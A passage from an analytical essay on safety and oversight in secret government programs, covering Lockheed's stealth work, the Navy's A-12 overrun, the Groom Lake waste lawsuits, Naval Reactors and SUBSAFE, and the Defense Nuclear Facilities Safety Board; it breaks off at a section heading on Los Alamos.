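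Both prototypes crashed during testing, though their pilots survived. The Air Force kept the F-117 secret until 1988, when it acknowledged three more crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years*. A Lockheed pilot survived the first, but the other two, in 1986 and 1987, killed their pilots. Open programs also lost many experimental aircraft, so these losses do not show that secrecy made the F-117 more dangerous.

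The safety evidence is more troubling for the workers who built the aircraft. Stealth aircraft use composite materials, made with resins and other chemicals that can harm workers. The Los Angeles Times' *OSHA, Pentagon Probing Health Concerns at Lockheed Plant* reported that about 75 workers at the Burbank plant sued Lockheed and its chemical suppliers, and about 150 filed workers' compensation claims. Some complained that they could not get proper treatment because security rules forbade them to discuss their work with their doctors.

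The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, inspected the plant late. The workers traced their exposure back to the early 1980s, but OSHA's local head told the Los Angeles Times that California officials had been responsible for the plant until July 1987 and that complaints began reaching OSHA only in August 1988 (*OSHA Probe Helps Suits, Lockheed Workers Say*).

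In 1989, OSHA proposed fining Lockheed $1.5 million, alleging that the company had kept poor records of who became sick or injured, had failed to label dangerous materials, and had not adequately warned workers about how to use them (Los Angeles Times, *$1.5-Million Fine Against Lockheed Urged by OSHA*). The poor injury records made the problem harder to investigate years later. A Lockheed executive rejected the claims of danger, citing the plant's modern ventilation and the company's safety awards (Los Angeles Times, *Executive at Lockheed Rejects Danger Claims*).

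In 1992 Lockheed settled with 624 workers on undisclosed terms and denied wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1992). Six years later, a jury ordered five chemical makers to pay 38 current and former Lockheed employees $785 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. The companies planned to appeal, according to Business Insurance's *Chemical makers to appeal $785 million jury award* (1998). Neither outcome proves that Lockheed poisoned anyone, since it settled without admitting fault and the jury was judging its suppliers. But Burbank was a known factory in a city, and workers there could at least sue and get a regulator to visit.

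### The missing documents at Lockheed

Lockheed also had trouble protecting its secrets. In February 1986 the Defense Department's security representative at the Burbank plant asked for 18 months of document inventories from a secret program, and the company could not produce them. It offered to count all its classified documents within a year, but then assigned fewer than three full-time staff to the work.

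Some employees took their concerns to a House subcommittee chaired by John Dingell of Michigan. According to Stars and Stripes (1986), Dingell said two employees who had alerted him to the missing documents had suffered abuse and been moved to other jobs. Once the subcommittee became involved, Lockheed assigned 25 to 30 people to the count.

Dingell asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to check. GAO's *Information Security* (1986) reports that Lockheed had about 40,000 secret and top-secret items to account for and found 1,460 discrepancies. By July 19, Lockheed had investigated 235 of them and said it had accounted for 224. It believed staff had accidentally destroyed seven of the other 11 documents, and it could not find the last four.

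The paperwork was unreliable too. Employees had signed forms certifying that they had witnessed the destruction of documents that still existed. They had also filled in destruction certificates for documents they only thought someone had destroyed a year or two earlier. Some documents had never entered the control system, so they could have disappeared without anyone noticing.

Lockheed's ordinary classified programs used basically the same control system as the secret program, and there it seemed to be working well. The main difference was that the Defense Investigative Service inspected the ordinary programs about every six months, and Lockheed's security staff told the GAO that they took extra care to avoid a bad report. The service did not inspect the secret program, because the military had kept responsibility for the security of some of its most sensitive contracts. The military's representative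 at the plant was inexperienced in document security and busy with other work.

The GAO had warned about this in 1983 and recommended that the service inspect special access contracts as well. The Defense Department refused, partly because using the service's inspectors would give more people access. It told its components to carry out the inspections instead, but the office responsible for the Lockheed program did not do them regularly. The GAO called it inconsistent to set up a special program for security reasons and then give its documents less protection than ordinary secrets.

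Northrop's stealth bomber program suggests that secrecy alone was not to blame. It was also a special access program, but the company and the Defense Department periodically audited its document controls, and the records were accurate, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1987). This comparison covers only two companies, but the comparison within Lockheed supports the same conclusion.

At a hearing in July 1986, Lockheed's chairman, Lawrence Kitchen, acknowledged "internal laxness", according to Stars and Stripes (1986). A Pentagon official testified that he had no evidence that the missing documents had reached outsiders but could not rule it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missing Stealth Data Believed Not in Soviet Hands*. Dingell complained that the Defense Department had not known about the losses until his subcommittee told it in June, according to the Los Angeles Times'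 *Secret Data Loss Brings Halt in Lockheed Funds*. The department's representative in Burbank had been asking for the inventories since February, so the warning seems to have stalled between the plant and the Pentagon.

### The Navy's A-12

Four years later, a warning about a much more expensive problem stalled inside the Pentagon. The A-12 Avenger II was a planned stealth bomber for aircraft carriers, which the Navy ran as a special access program from the start. (Lockheed's A-12, a CIA spy plane from the Skunk Works, was a different aircraft.) The main dangers its managers hid were cost and delay, which are easier to measure than most hazards. Two official investigations later traced who had known about them.

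McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the contract to develop the Navy's A-12 in January 1988 and were due to fly the first aircraft in June 1990. The Navy and the companies would share any overrun up to a ceiling of about $4.8 billion, and the companies would pay everything above it, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The companies had too little experience with the composite materials they needed. They were also competing with each other for an Air Force fighter and seemed unwilling to share technology, a Pentagon analyst said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991).

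The program did produce reliable cost data. Each month the contractors reported the planned value of the work they had finished and what they had spent on it. The cost performance index is that value divided by the spending, and an index below 1 means the work is costing more than planned. By late 1990 the A-12's index was 0.71. Dividing the contract's target cost of $3.98 billion by 0.71 gives a final cost of about $5.6 billion, so the project would have far exceeded its ceiling even if performance had got no worse.

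In 1989 a Navy cost analyst gave the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, a range of estimates that went up to $200 million above the ceiling. Elberfeld reported a lower figure of his own to his superiors that November and the following February. In October 1989 the Pentagon comptroller's staff also projected a $500 million overrun in a draft budget decision. Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett and John Betti, the under secretary of defense in charge of buying weapons, disagreed with it, and the draft never reached the deputy secretary of defense.

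Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs in December 1989. The next month, a team of Pentagon cost estimators visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth. Security rules required them to hand their notes to the company, which was supposed to have them checked for classified information and then send them on. The company lost one set of notes and then concluded that the set had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General objected to any procedure that gave a contractor control over the notes of the officials overseeing it.

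Gary Christle, the person best qualified to read the A-12's cost data, had still not seen it. He ran a Pentagon office that checked cost reports on large contracts and often found overruns before the military services identified or admitted them. The A-12's classification had kept his office out, according to *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026). Wayne Abba was one of Christle's analysts and admired him, so his account is partisan, but the Inspector General agrees on this point. The Navy sent the cost reports to the Pentagon every quarter, but officials there kept them under special access rules.

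Christle's office finally got access on March 26, 1990. One of his analysts was read in that day and told him the contract was a disaster. Christle checked the figures and concluded within about a day that the program would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion.

People still did not believe Christle after he gained access. His boss mentioned an overrun to Cheney at briefings on March 28 and April 5, but nobody presented it as a serious warning. Betti heard the full estimate on April 4 and called the contractors on April 13. General Dynamics conceded that the overrun might reach $300 million but said the companies could absorb it, while McDonnell Douglas denied that there would be one. Betti then sent Cheney a memorandum that gave the contractors' views but left out his own staff's. He later explained that Christle was "very knowledgeable" but a "new kid on the block" on the A-12, though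 Christle was new to it only because the secrecy rules had kept him out.

On April 18 Christle presented his estimate to Gerald Cann, the Navy's head of weapons buying, but as an example of a cost-analysis method. Cann said he wanted to learn more about the method. Eight days later, Cheney told Congress that the program was going well.

The contractors admitted to Elberfeld on May 4 that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. Elberfeld wanted to brief Cann frankly, but Rear Admiral John Calvert, who stood between them in the chain of command, refused to take Cann a problem without a solution. Calvert told Elberfeld to cut his points to a two-page paper, which then shrank to one page. Before a meeting with Cann about buying the first six production aircraft, Calvert told Elberfeld not to bring the paper, and Elberfeld did not mention the problem at the meeting. The Navy ordered the six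 aircraft on May 31 for about $1.2 billion. The next day, the contractors announced that the first flight would be late, that they could not absorb the overrun, and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

Garrett ordered an inquiry under Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer. The Beach report of November 1990 concluded that the existing controls were good enough to reveal the problems, but people had not used them properly. It found that Elberfeld had shown poor judgment, though it accepted that he had repeatedly told his superiors about major challenges. It also blamed two admirals, Calvert for failing to inform Cann and another for weak oversight. The Navy forced one of the admirals to retire and reassigned the other and Elberfeld. Government auditors and contract officers at the two plants had also failed to compare payments properly with the work done before approving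 them.

Beach therefore put most of the blame on ordinary optimism and self-interest. Elberfeld wanted to protect his aircraft, and an official forecast of an overrun would have reduced the contractors' payments. The report treated access limits as a lesser problem. Abba lists fixing "shortfalls in oversight due to security requirements" as one of its six important recommendations on cost control. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives secrecy more weight, counting it among four causes, because managers kept the secretaries' staff away, abandoned standard reporting and passed on information orally.

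Beach's emphasis seems right, because several people who had access saw the overrun coming and their superiors ignored them. But secrecy also did harm. If Christle's office had read the monthly reports from the beginning, it would probably have found the overrun in 1989, and Betti could not have dismissed him as a newcomer.

The inquiry was not fully independent, because Betti had appointed Christle and two other members of his own staff to the team. The inquiry found that Betti had acted appropriately, but the Inspector General disagreed and faulted him for accepting general assurances without making the Navy or the contractors show where Christle was wrong. Betti resigned in December. Beach also concluded that neither Cann nor Garrett had reason to expect large new overruns, which is hard to reconcile with Christle's presentation to Cann or with Garrett's objection to the comptroller's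 forecast.

Cheney refused to bail out the program, and the Navy cancelled it on January 7, 1991. *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* (Math and Hathaway, 1991) reports that the Navy had spent nearly $3 billion by then. The aircraft had never flown, and officials still could not say how much it would cost to finish developing it. The Navy estimated $7.5 billion plus its own expenses, while independent Pentagon estimators thought it would be $10.6 billion or more. The contractors sued, and the parties did not settle until 2014.

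The A-12 was an extreme case of a wider weakness in oversight. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) reported that the Defense Department monitored its special access programs less well than its other programs, with weaker internal controls and record-keeping. By then the department's inspector general and the services' auditors had increased their oversight of these programs.

### Groom Lake

Some Skunk Works aircraft first flew at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51. Former workers there alleged that the government had burned hazardous waste in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They said the fumes had given them breathing problems, rashes and cancers, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Poisoning case dismissal compelled state secrets privilege*.

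The main federal law on hazardous waste seemed to support them. It requires every federal agency, including the military, to publish an inventory of its waste sites, and it requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to inspect those sites and make the reports public. The president can exempt a site from any requirement if that is in the "paramount interest" of the United States, but must report the exemption to Congress and can extend it beyond a year only by renewing it.

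In 1994 the workers brought two lawsuits under this law. Helen Frost, a worker's widow, and others sued the Air Force over its handling of the waste. Stella Kasza, whose late husband Wally had been a sheet metal worker at the base, and others sued the EPA for failing to inspect it. Most of the other plaintiffs sued anonymously.

After the suit against the EPA began, inspectors examined the base between December 1994 and March 1995, and the Air Force gave the agency an inventory of its waste. The two agencies also signed an agreement on future inspections. The trial judge found that the lawsuit had caused all of this.

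Kasza still could not see the reports. The EPA gave its inspection report only to Nevada officials with the right clearances. The judge ruled that the law required publication unless the president granted an exemption, and President Clinton granted a narrow one in September 1995. The base still had to follow the rules on handling waste, but nobody had to disclose classified information about the base to unauthorized people.

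In Frost's suit, the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a court if disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department concerned must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security, but must give the government's view the "utmost deference". If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence is excluded, however much the other side needs it.

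Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed the privilege over ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". She relied on the mosaic theory, which holds that an enemy can combine individually harmless facts to learn something damaging. The theory has some force here, since the chemicals in a waste pit might help a specialist work out what a stealth aircraft is made of. But the Air Force also argued that the privilege covered any evidence of whether the base had hazardous waste at all. All of Frost's claims depended on that fact, and the judge ruled for the Air Force.

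The workers appealed both rulings. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the Ninth Circuit read the Air Force's secret explanations in private and found them convincing. It held that the "very subject matter" of Frost's suit was a state secret, so the suit could not go to trial in any form. It also upheld Clinton's exemption and ruled most of Kasza's claims moot because the EPA had inspected the base. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1998, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998).

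Judge Wallace Tashima agreed with the outcome but not with all of the reasoning. He argued that Congress had already decided how to keep secrets under the waste law, by making the president personally answerable for each exemption and requiring annual renewal and a report to Congress. If a department head could get the same secrecy by claiming the privilege in court, none of those safeguards would apply. The majority replied that the two served different purposes, because the exemption excuses a site from the law and the privilege only keeps evidence out of a lawsuit. Tashima's argument is stronger on oversight, since a secret that someone must justify every year is less likely to be kept after the reason for it has gone.

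The inspection was still useful, because the EPA was a separate agency whose inspectors saw the base and could presumably press the Air Force to correct whatever they found. State officials with security clearances could read the results. But the workers wanted to know what they had breathed ten or fifteen years earlier, and the court refused to order the EPA to reconstruct reports for past years. Even a report on those years would not have helped their doctors or lawyers if it had stayed secret. The public could not tell whether the inspectors had found a serious problem or whether anyone had fixed it.

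Some of the information may not have needed such protection. During the case, the two sides argued behind closed doors about an Air Force manual that the workers said was already public and the Air Force said was classified. *Groom Lake-Related Environmental Data Found Online* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that in 2006 a researcher, Stephen Schwartz, found data of the kind the government had withheld. They were in another Air Force manual, which the Air Force had cleared for release and put online. That manual told emergency crews which hazardous substances burning aircraft wreckage gives off.

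## Naval Reactors: strict safety review inside a closed organization

Naval Reactors, the office in charge of nuclear propulsion in the US Navy, is the strongest evidence that a closed organization can police itself. It oversees the design of reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers, controls the training of their operators, and writes and enforces its own safety rules. It keeps most of its technical requirements secret. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer and engineer, founded the office in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years.

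Like Kelly Johnson at the Skunk Works, Rickover kept his headquarters small and wanted complete control of his program. But Johnson cut back on reports and repeated inspections, while Rickover demanded a great many of both.

### How Rickover's office worked

Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear research. He needed both because the Navy designed and operated the ships while the commission developed the reactors, according to *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* (2003), congressional testimony by Rickover's third successor as director. Holding both posts let one person control a reactor from the first drawing to its disposal, and neither agency could blame the other for an accident.

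NASA (2003) examined the office in detail to compare it with the space shuttle program. Headquarters then had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 worked in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and contractors. They supervised two government laboratories that had about 5,500 employees and worked only for the office.

Rickover personally chose every member of the headquarters staff and every officer who entered the program, and Bowman still did so in 2003. New engineers spent two weeks at a working training reactor and six months studying nuclear engineering. Many stayed for life, and the senior managers averaged more than 25 years in the program. An engineer who designed a component could therefore expect to deal with its faults decades later.

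About 50 people reported directly to Bowman. The heads of the field offices and the contractors' general managers wrote to him every two weeks, and many managers one level down wrote every four weeks. The captains of nuclear ships wrote every quarter, or every month during maintenance. If one manager held back bad news, it could still reach Bowman by another route. The manager of the Navy's A-12 bomber had no such route.

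Technical decisions began with a written recommendation from a laboratory or another contractor, which had to prepare it without first asking headquarters to agree. The recommendation had to include any dissenting opinions and the reasons for rejecting them. A headquarters engineer then wrote a reply and circulated it to the specialists concerned. Each had to be satisfied with the whole action as well as the part in their own field. The director received a pink copy at the same time and could put the reply on hold. If the engineers and their section heads could not agree, the dissenters wrote out their case and the director decided.

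Rickover wanted these arguments on paper. "Nothing so sharpens the thought process as writing down one's arguments," he said. If nobody disagreed, managers had to look for objections themselves.

The office had a small section that did the reactor safety analyses, dealt with civilian regulators and checked whether the rest of the office was getting used to a danger, but it had no veto. The laboratories had their own safety committees, which could comment on a proposal but not block it. Bowman wanted safety to be "mainstreamed", with every engineer responsible for it and no separate department imposing it on the others. He once told military equal-opportunity staff that he planned to make their jobs unnecessary, because a good organization would not need specialists to remind managers to do the right thing.

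People closer to the reactors did have the authority to stop work. Field office staff made unannounced visits to shipyards on any of the three daily shifts and could halt an unsafe operation. When a shipyard tested a new reactor, the shipyard, the crew, the design laboratory and the field office each had a representative in a joint group. Its decisions had to be unanimous, and its members could stop an operation if the plant became unsafe. The field office staff were independent of the shipyard, which could not dismiss them, but not of Naval Reactors.

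The office also removed some common reasons for hiding problems. It paid its main contractors a fixed fee on top of their costs, with no bonuses, so they earned nothing extra by finishing early. After a mishap, managers quickly gathered the people involved to establish the facts without assigning blame. Ships and laboratories had to report even small departures from normal operation, and the director received a copy of each report.

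### Executive Order 12344

Much of this depended on Rickover's personal standing, and he retired in 1982. On February 1 of that year, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the arrangement. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) requires one person to head the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's work. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and the president must approve the appointment. The term is eight years, and the secretaries of the Navy and Energy can shorten or extend it only if both agree.

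These terms protect the director from pressure over money and schedules. An admiral in an ordinary two- or three-year post can approve a shortcut and leave before anything goes wrong, but a director who serves for eight years will probably still be there. The Navy secretary also cannot act alone to remove a director who refuses to let a ship sail. Congress wrote the order's provisions into law in 1984, and a section it added to the U.S. Code in December 2025, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), keeps them in force until another law changes them.

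### The loss of USS Thresher

Naval Reactors was responsible for the reactor and its machinery, not for keeping water out of the submarine. On April 10, 1963, USS Thresher, the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines, sank during a test dive off New England. All 129 people on board died.

Nobody knows exactly what happened to Thresher. The Navy's best reconstruction, given in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), begins with the ship's pipes, which had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of these joints with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14 percent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints in the whole ship would have been substandard, but the Navy did not delay her to test the rest.

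The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then caused short circuits, the reactor shut down, and the ship lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes.

If this is right, the reactor did not cause the disaster, but its shutdown took away one way the crew could have escaped it. Naval Reactors does not count the loss as a reactor accident. A safety office's record covers only the hazards assigned to it, and a ship can sink from a combination of faults that different offices are responsible for.

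### How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

The Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, less than two months later. Its only aims are to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. The program does not cover fire, weapons or the reactor.

The Navy begins certification by listing every structure, system and component that is critical to those two aims and marking them on diagrams to define a boundary. SUBSAFE's rules apply to everything inside this boundary, including repairs, for the rest of the submarine's life. Anyone who opens a system within it must record the work and show that the system is back in its certified condition.

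The Navy also requires "objective quality evidence", which means records made when the work was done and signed by the worker, such as weld forms and pressure-test results. Without these records the submarine fails certification, even if the work was perfect, and a manager's assurance that a weld is sound cannot replace them. General assurances of that kind had helped to hide the A-12's overrun.

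Three parties must agree before a submarine goes to sea. The program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence. A technical authority decides whether the submarine meets the requirements, and only that authority can approve an exception. A separate safety and quality office checks that everyone has followed the rules. According to Sullivan, each of the three can stop the certification until the problem is resolved. The Navy also audits a sample of the work on each submarine and periodically audits every organization that does such work, including its own headquarters.

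The three are only partly separate. After a major overhaul, the technical representative and the safety office both work for the admiral who certifies the submarine. But another directorate has the final say on technical requirements, so that admiral cannot relax a standard alone.

Sullivan reported that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the 40 years before his testimony it lost one, compared with about 13 at the earlier rate. That submarine, USS Scorpion, sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, and the Navy has not lost another at sea since. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause outside the program's scope.

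SUBSAFE does not explain all of the improvement, because the earlier period begins with the primitive boats of the First World War, and submarines would have become safer anyway as designs and training improved. But the Navy found deficiencies in the specifications, construction, maintenance and operating procedures of Thresher, one of the most advanced submarines in the world, so new technology had not fixed these problems by itself.

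After several incidents in the mid-1980s, a group of senior experts reviewed the program and found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat requirements as goals. A more independent safety office, which the Navy had set up in 1985, helped uncover the problem. The Navy caught this decline before it led to the loss of a ship, though more than twenty years after Thresher sank.

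### The reactor record and who has checked it

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reported that it operated 97 reactors at the end of 2024 and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation. Its ships had traveled over 177 million miles on nuclear power. NASA found in 2003 that the program had never had a reactor accident, and no accident since then is publicly known.

This record is impressive, but it cannot show that accidents are extremely rare. If accidents happened at random, once every 2,500 reactor-years on average, the chance of having none in 7,600 reactor-years would be about 5 percent. With 97 reactors, that rate would mean an accident roughly every 26 years. Ruling out accidents rarer than that requires examining how the reactors work and how the office runs them.

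The program's annual radiation measurements provide more evidence. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*, report that the total dose to the program's workers and sailors in 2025 was about 2 percent of the 1966 peak, although the Navy had more nuclear ships than in 1966. The program adopted an annual limit of 5 rem per person in 1967, 27 years before the federal government's took effect, and nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. But the program collected these figures, its staff wrote the report, and its director approved it. The program also did not issue its general public report, known as the Gray Book, from 2021 to 2024, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* (2025).

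Few outsiders check the reactors themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, reviews the classified safety analysis for each new naval design. So does the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that used to advise the Atomic Energy Commission. Both are competent and independent of the Navy, but they mainly review new designs, and a naval reactor does not need the commission's license. NASA found no other regular outside review of naval reactor safety. Congress has given the nuclear weapons sites an outside safety board.

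The most thorough known external audit took place in the early 1990s, when the GAO spent 14 months reviewing Naval Reactors' environmental, health and safety practices. According to NASA, the GAO's auditors had unrestricted access to staff, facilities and records. They read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports from the program's nine land-based prototype reactors and looked at 919 field-office audits of the laboratories from a three-year period. Most of the incidents were trivial, such as blown fuses and loose wires. The GAO told Congress that it had found "no significant deficiencies".

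Large numbers of trivial reports are reassuring, because staff who report a blown fuse will probably report something worse. The GAO could also check Naval Reactors' account of itself against thousands of documents written before anyone knew auditors would read them. But its visit took place more than thirty years ago and covered laboratories and prototypes on land, not warships at sea.

### What NASA learned

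NASA began comparing its methods with the Navy's in August 2002. On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers had already decided that the damage was only a maintenance problem. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), nobody at a key meeting asked for minority views or a technical paper, and the official minutes did not mention the foam.

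The board contrasted this with Naval Reactors, where managers had to look for dissent. It also noted that Naval Reactors had trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of Challenger, the NASA shuttle lost in 1986. NASA had no required course of this kind, and its senior managers did not attend the Navy's seminar until its 143rd session, in May 2003.

The board's main lesson was that the people who set technical requirements and grant exceptions should be independent of managers responsible for cost and schedule. SUBSAFE fits this lesson well, but Naval Reactors fits it only below the director, to whom both its technical heads and its project managers answer. NASA noticed that Naval Reactors was organized more like the shuttle program than like SUBSAFE, since both settled safety disputes within their own chain of command. The board criticized the shuttle program for controlling both engineering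 and safety and for deciding how much safety oversight it needed, both of which Naval Reactors also did.

Organizational structure therefore cannot explain why NASA lost two shuttles while Naval Reactors had no reactor accidents. NASA noted that Naval Reactors set requirements its engineers could meet and rarely allowed exceptions, while NASA itself set ambitious goals and routinely signed waivers when a design fell short. The machines also differed. Naval reactors have wide safety margins and usually give operators time to respond, but a fault in a shuttle could become a disaster very quickly. NASA's team proposed SUBSAFE as the model for independent safety checks at its own agency.

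Both comparisons came partly from people with ties to Naval Reactors. Its safety director helped write NASA's description of the office and signed it. The Columbia board's support staff included four people from Naval Reactors' headquarters, at least one of whom still worked there, and one from its Knolls laboratory, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association. These five knew the subject well, but they had spent much of their careers in the program the board praised.

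### The exam cheating at Charleston

In February 2014, a senior enlisted sailor at the Navy's reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, reported that colleagues were cheating on the written exams for qualifying as instructors. Admiral John Richardson, then director of Naval Reactors, said the sailor "recognized that this was wrong", according to Military Times' *Navy probing alleged cheating on nuke reactor work* (2014).

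*34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that sailors passed around a file of old exams and answer keys for at least seven years, and that the file had probably gone missing between 2004 and 2006. The Navy expelled 34 sailors and opened a criminal investigation into the ten most serious cases. According to PBS, the Navy implicated 78 sailors in all, and their commanding officers apparently did not know about the cheating.

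The cheating did not cause an accident, and the Navy believed that it was confined to one unit. But it damaged one of the program's most important safeguards, since Naval Reactors relies on exams to know that its operators understand the reactor. In 2003 headquarters was sending about 20 senior people to evaluate each training site every two years. If it kept to that schedule, at least three teams visited Charleston without discovering the answer keys. This kind of cheating is easy to miss when inspectors check whether trainees have passed their exams.

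One sailor reported misconduct that the audits had missed. Rickover's supporters can fairly say that his emphasis on personal responsibility was meant to encourage this, and the Navy acted quickly once it knew. But dozens of other sailors had taken part or kept quiet for years, even though the organization selected people for integrity.

### One director and a familiar machine

The system has lasted more than four decades under Rickover's successors, so it does not depend on one extraordinary man, but it still depends heavily on whoever is director. The director sets the standards, chooses the staff, settles their disputes and approves the published safety figures. Engineers can dissent as forcefully as they like, but nobody inside the office has the authority to stop the director. The two secretaries could remove a bad director early, but they would first have to find out that something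 was wrong, and much of what they know about the reactors comes from the director's office.

The technology makes self-policing easier. By 2003 Naval Reactors had built 27 reactor designs, installed them in 210 ships and operated 500 reactor cores. It avoided changing a design without a clear benefit. The reactors regulate themselves to some extent. The office could also study accidents at civilian and Army reactors, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. When USS Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, went to sea in 1955, there was very little experience to draw on, so experience does not explain the office's early success. Even then, engineers understood the basic physics and could test a full-size reactor on land. They could also measure radiation with instruments, which makes a leak hard to hide from the crew or from a foreign port.

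The people in charge also share some of the danger. The director personally supervises a new reactor's first trials at sea, and Sullivan testified that designers and senior managers routinely go on submarine trials. The Army officers who decided not to warn residents near the Trinity test had no comparable stake in the residents' safety.

Naval Reactors can also take its time. Bowman told Congress that when his engineers needed more time or money, they asked for it. SUBSAFE had some protection from budget pressure too, but Sullivan worried in 2003 that staff cuts would leave the Navy with too few people to check the work. In 2026 the Navy began moving roughly 70 percent of the work and staff out of the Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs SUBSAFE and houses Naval Reactors. The Naval Reactors Historical Association says the effect on Naval Reactors is not yet public.

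## The nuclear weapons laboratories and their outside safety board

Congress created a small federal agency, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), to inspect the plants and laboratories that make nuclear weapons, whereas no outside body regularly inspects the Navy's reactors. The board's engineers have security clearances, walk through plutonium plants, and publish much of what they find about safety. The board advises the secretary of energy, whose department owns the sites and pays contractors to run them. The department cannot appoint or dismiss the board's members, so the board's reviews of these classified sites count as external audits.

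### Why Congress chose an adviser

The Energy Department and its predecessors ran the weapons complex for nearly half a century without independent outside oversight, according to the five-year report to Congress by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). By the late 1980s, many of the aging plants had serious health and safety problems. A history published by DNFSB lists several pressures for outside control, including the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster and the fading of the arms race. The government had also begun to lift the secrecy around the plants' safety risks and pollution, which Congress would have needed to know about before it could act.

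In September 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) as an adviser instead of putting the sites under a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The energy secretary remained responsible for safety. The main worry was that a regulator would delay weapons work. The secretaries of defense and energy and the laboratory directors warned about the effects of such delays, according to the board's report on external regulation. The report endorsed Congress's decision, though the board had an interest in that conclusion because a regulator might have replaced it.

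The board is therefore weak by design. It cannot fine anyone or close a site. Under Title 42 of the US Code, neither its objections to a design nor an unfinished review can delay the construction of a new plant.

### Inspectors, reports and recommendations

The board is supposed to have five members, all experts in nuclear safety, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The energy secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. According to a letter from DNFSB (2026) to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, the secretary may turn someone away only if they lack the right clearance or don't need the access for their job. The law therefore prevents the secretary from choosing reviewers the way the White House chose which lawyers could review its warrantless surveillance program.

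The board is entitled to any information about the weapons that it needs for its work, though it does not oversee their design. This access matters most at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble warheads and take them apart. To judge whether test equipment might send electricity into a nuclear explosive, an engineer has to know something about the explosive.

The board's resident inspectors work full time at the main sites (five in 2018, according to Defense Daily). The board keeps them on duty even when the rest of the government shuts down for lack of funding (DNFSB, 2026). For decades its staff also sat in on the department's safety meetings and read its site databases, so they could hear about a problem while managers were still arguing over it, long before anyone wrote a polished summary for outsiders.

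The inspectors write short public reports, weekly at the main sites. The law forbids the board to publish information legally protected from disclosure, so the reports concentrate on what people did and which rules they broke. A one-page report dated September 1, 2017 described a violation at Los Alamos. After discovering the problem, the crew moved nuclear material twice more for reasons of "product quality and security", although their training required them to report a possible deviation, according to a press article kept by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group. The board did not say whether the shell involved contained plutonium, according to the Daily Herald's *Oversight panel*.

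Readers could learn from this that the crew had carried on when they should have stopped, but not how close they had come to an accident. It disclosed nothing useful about a weapon. Michael Golay, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained the general danger to reporters but said he could not comment on the specific conditions at Los Alamos. The public no longer has to trust the laboratory alone about how serious an event was, but it still has to trust the board.

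The board's strongest tool is the formal recommendation, a letter that the energy secretary must answer publicly but can reject. In 2019 the board recommended safety improvements at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. The board feared that an earthquake could start a fire and expose nearby workers to tritium. The department rejected the recommendation but was still making upgrades in 2023, when the board used its lesser power to demand reports and asked for a yearly account of them.

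Workers can also take a concern straight to the board. In October 2025 the board published an investigation that began with allegations about Pantex's quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe while people work on them. The investigators found 19 ways to improve safety. The Lockheed employees who reported missing documents in the 1980s had no such specialist agency and went to a congressman.

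### The halt at the Los Alamos plutonium facility

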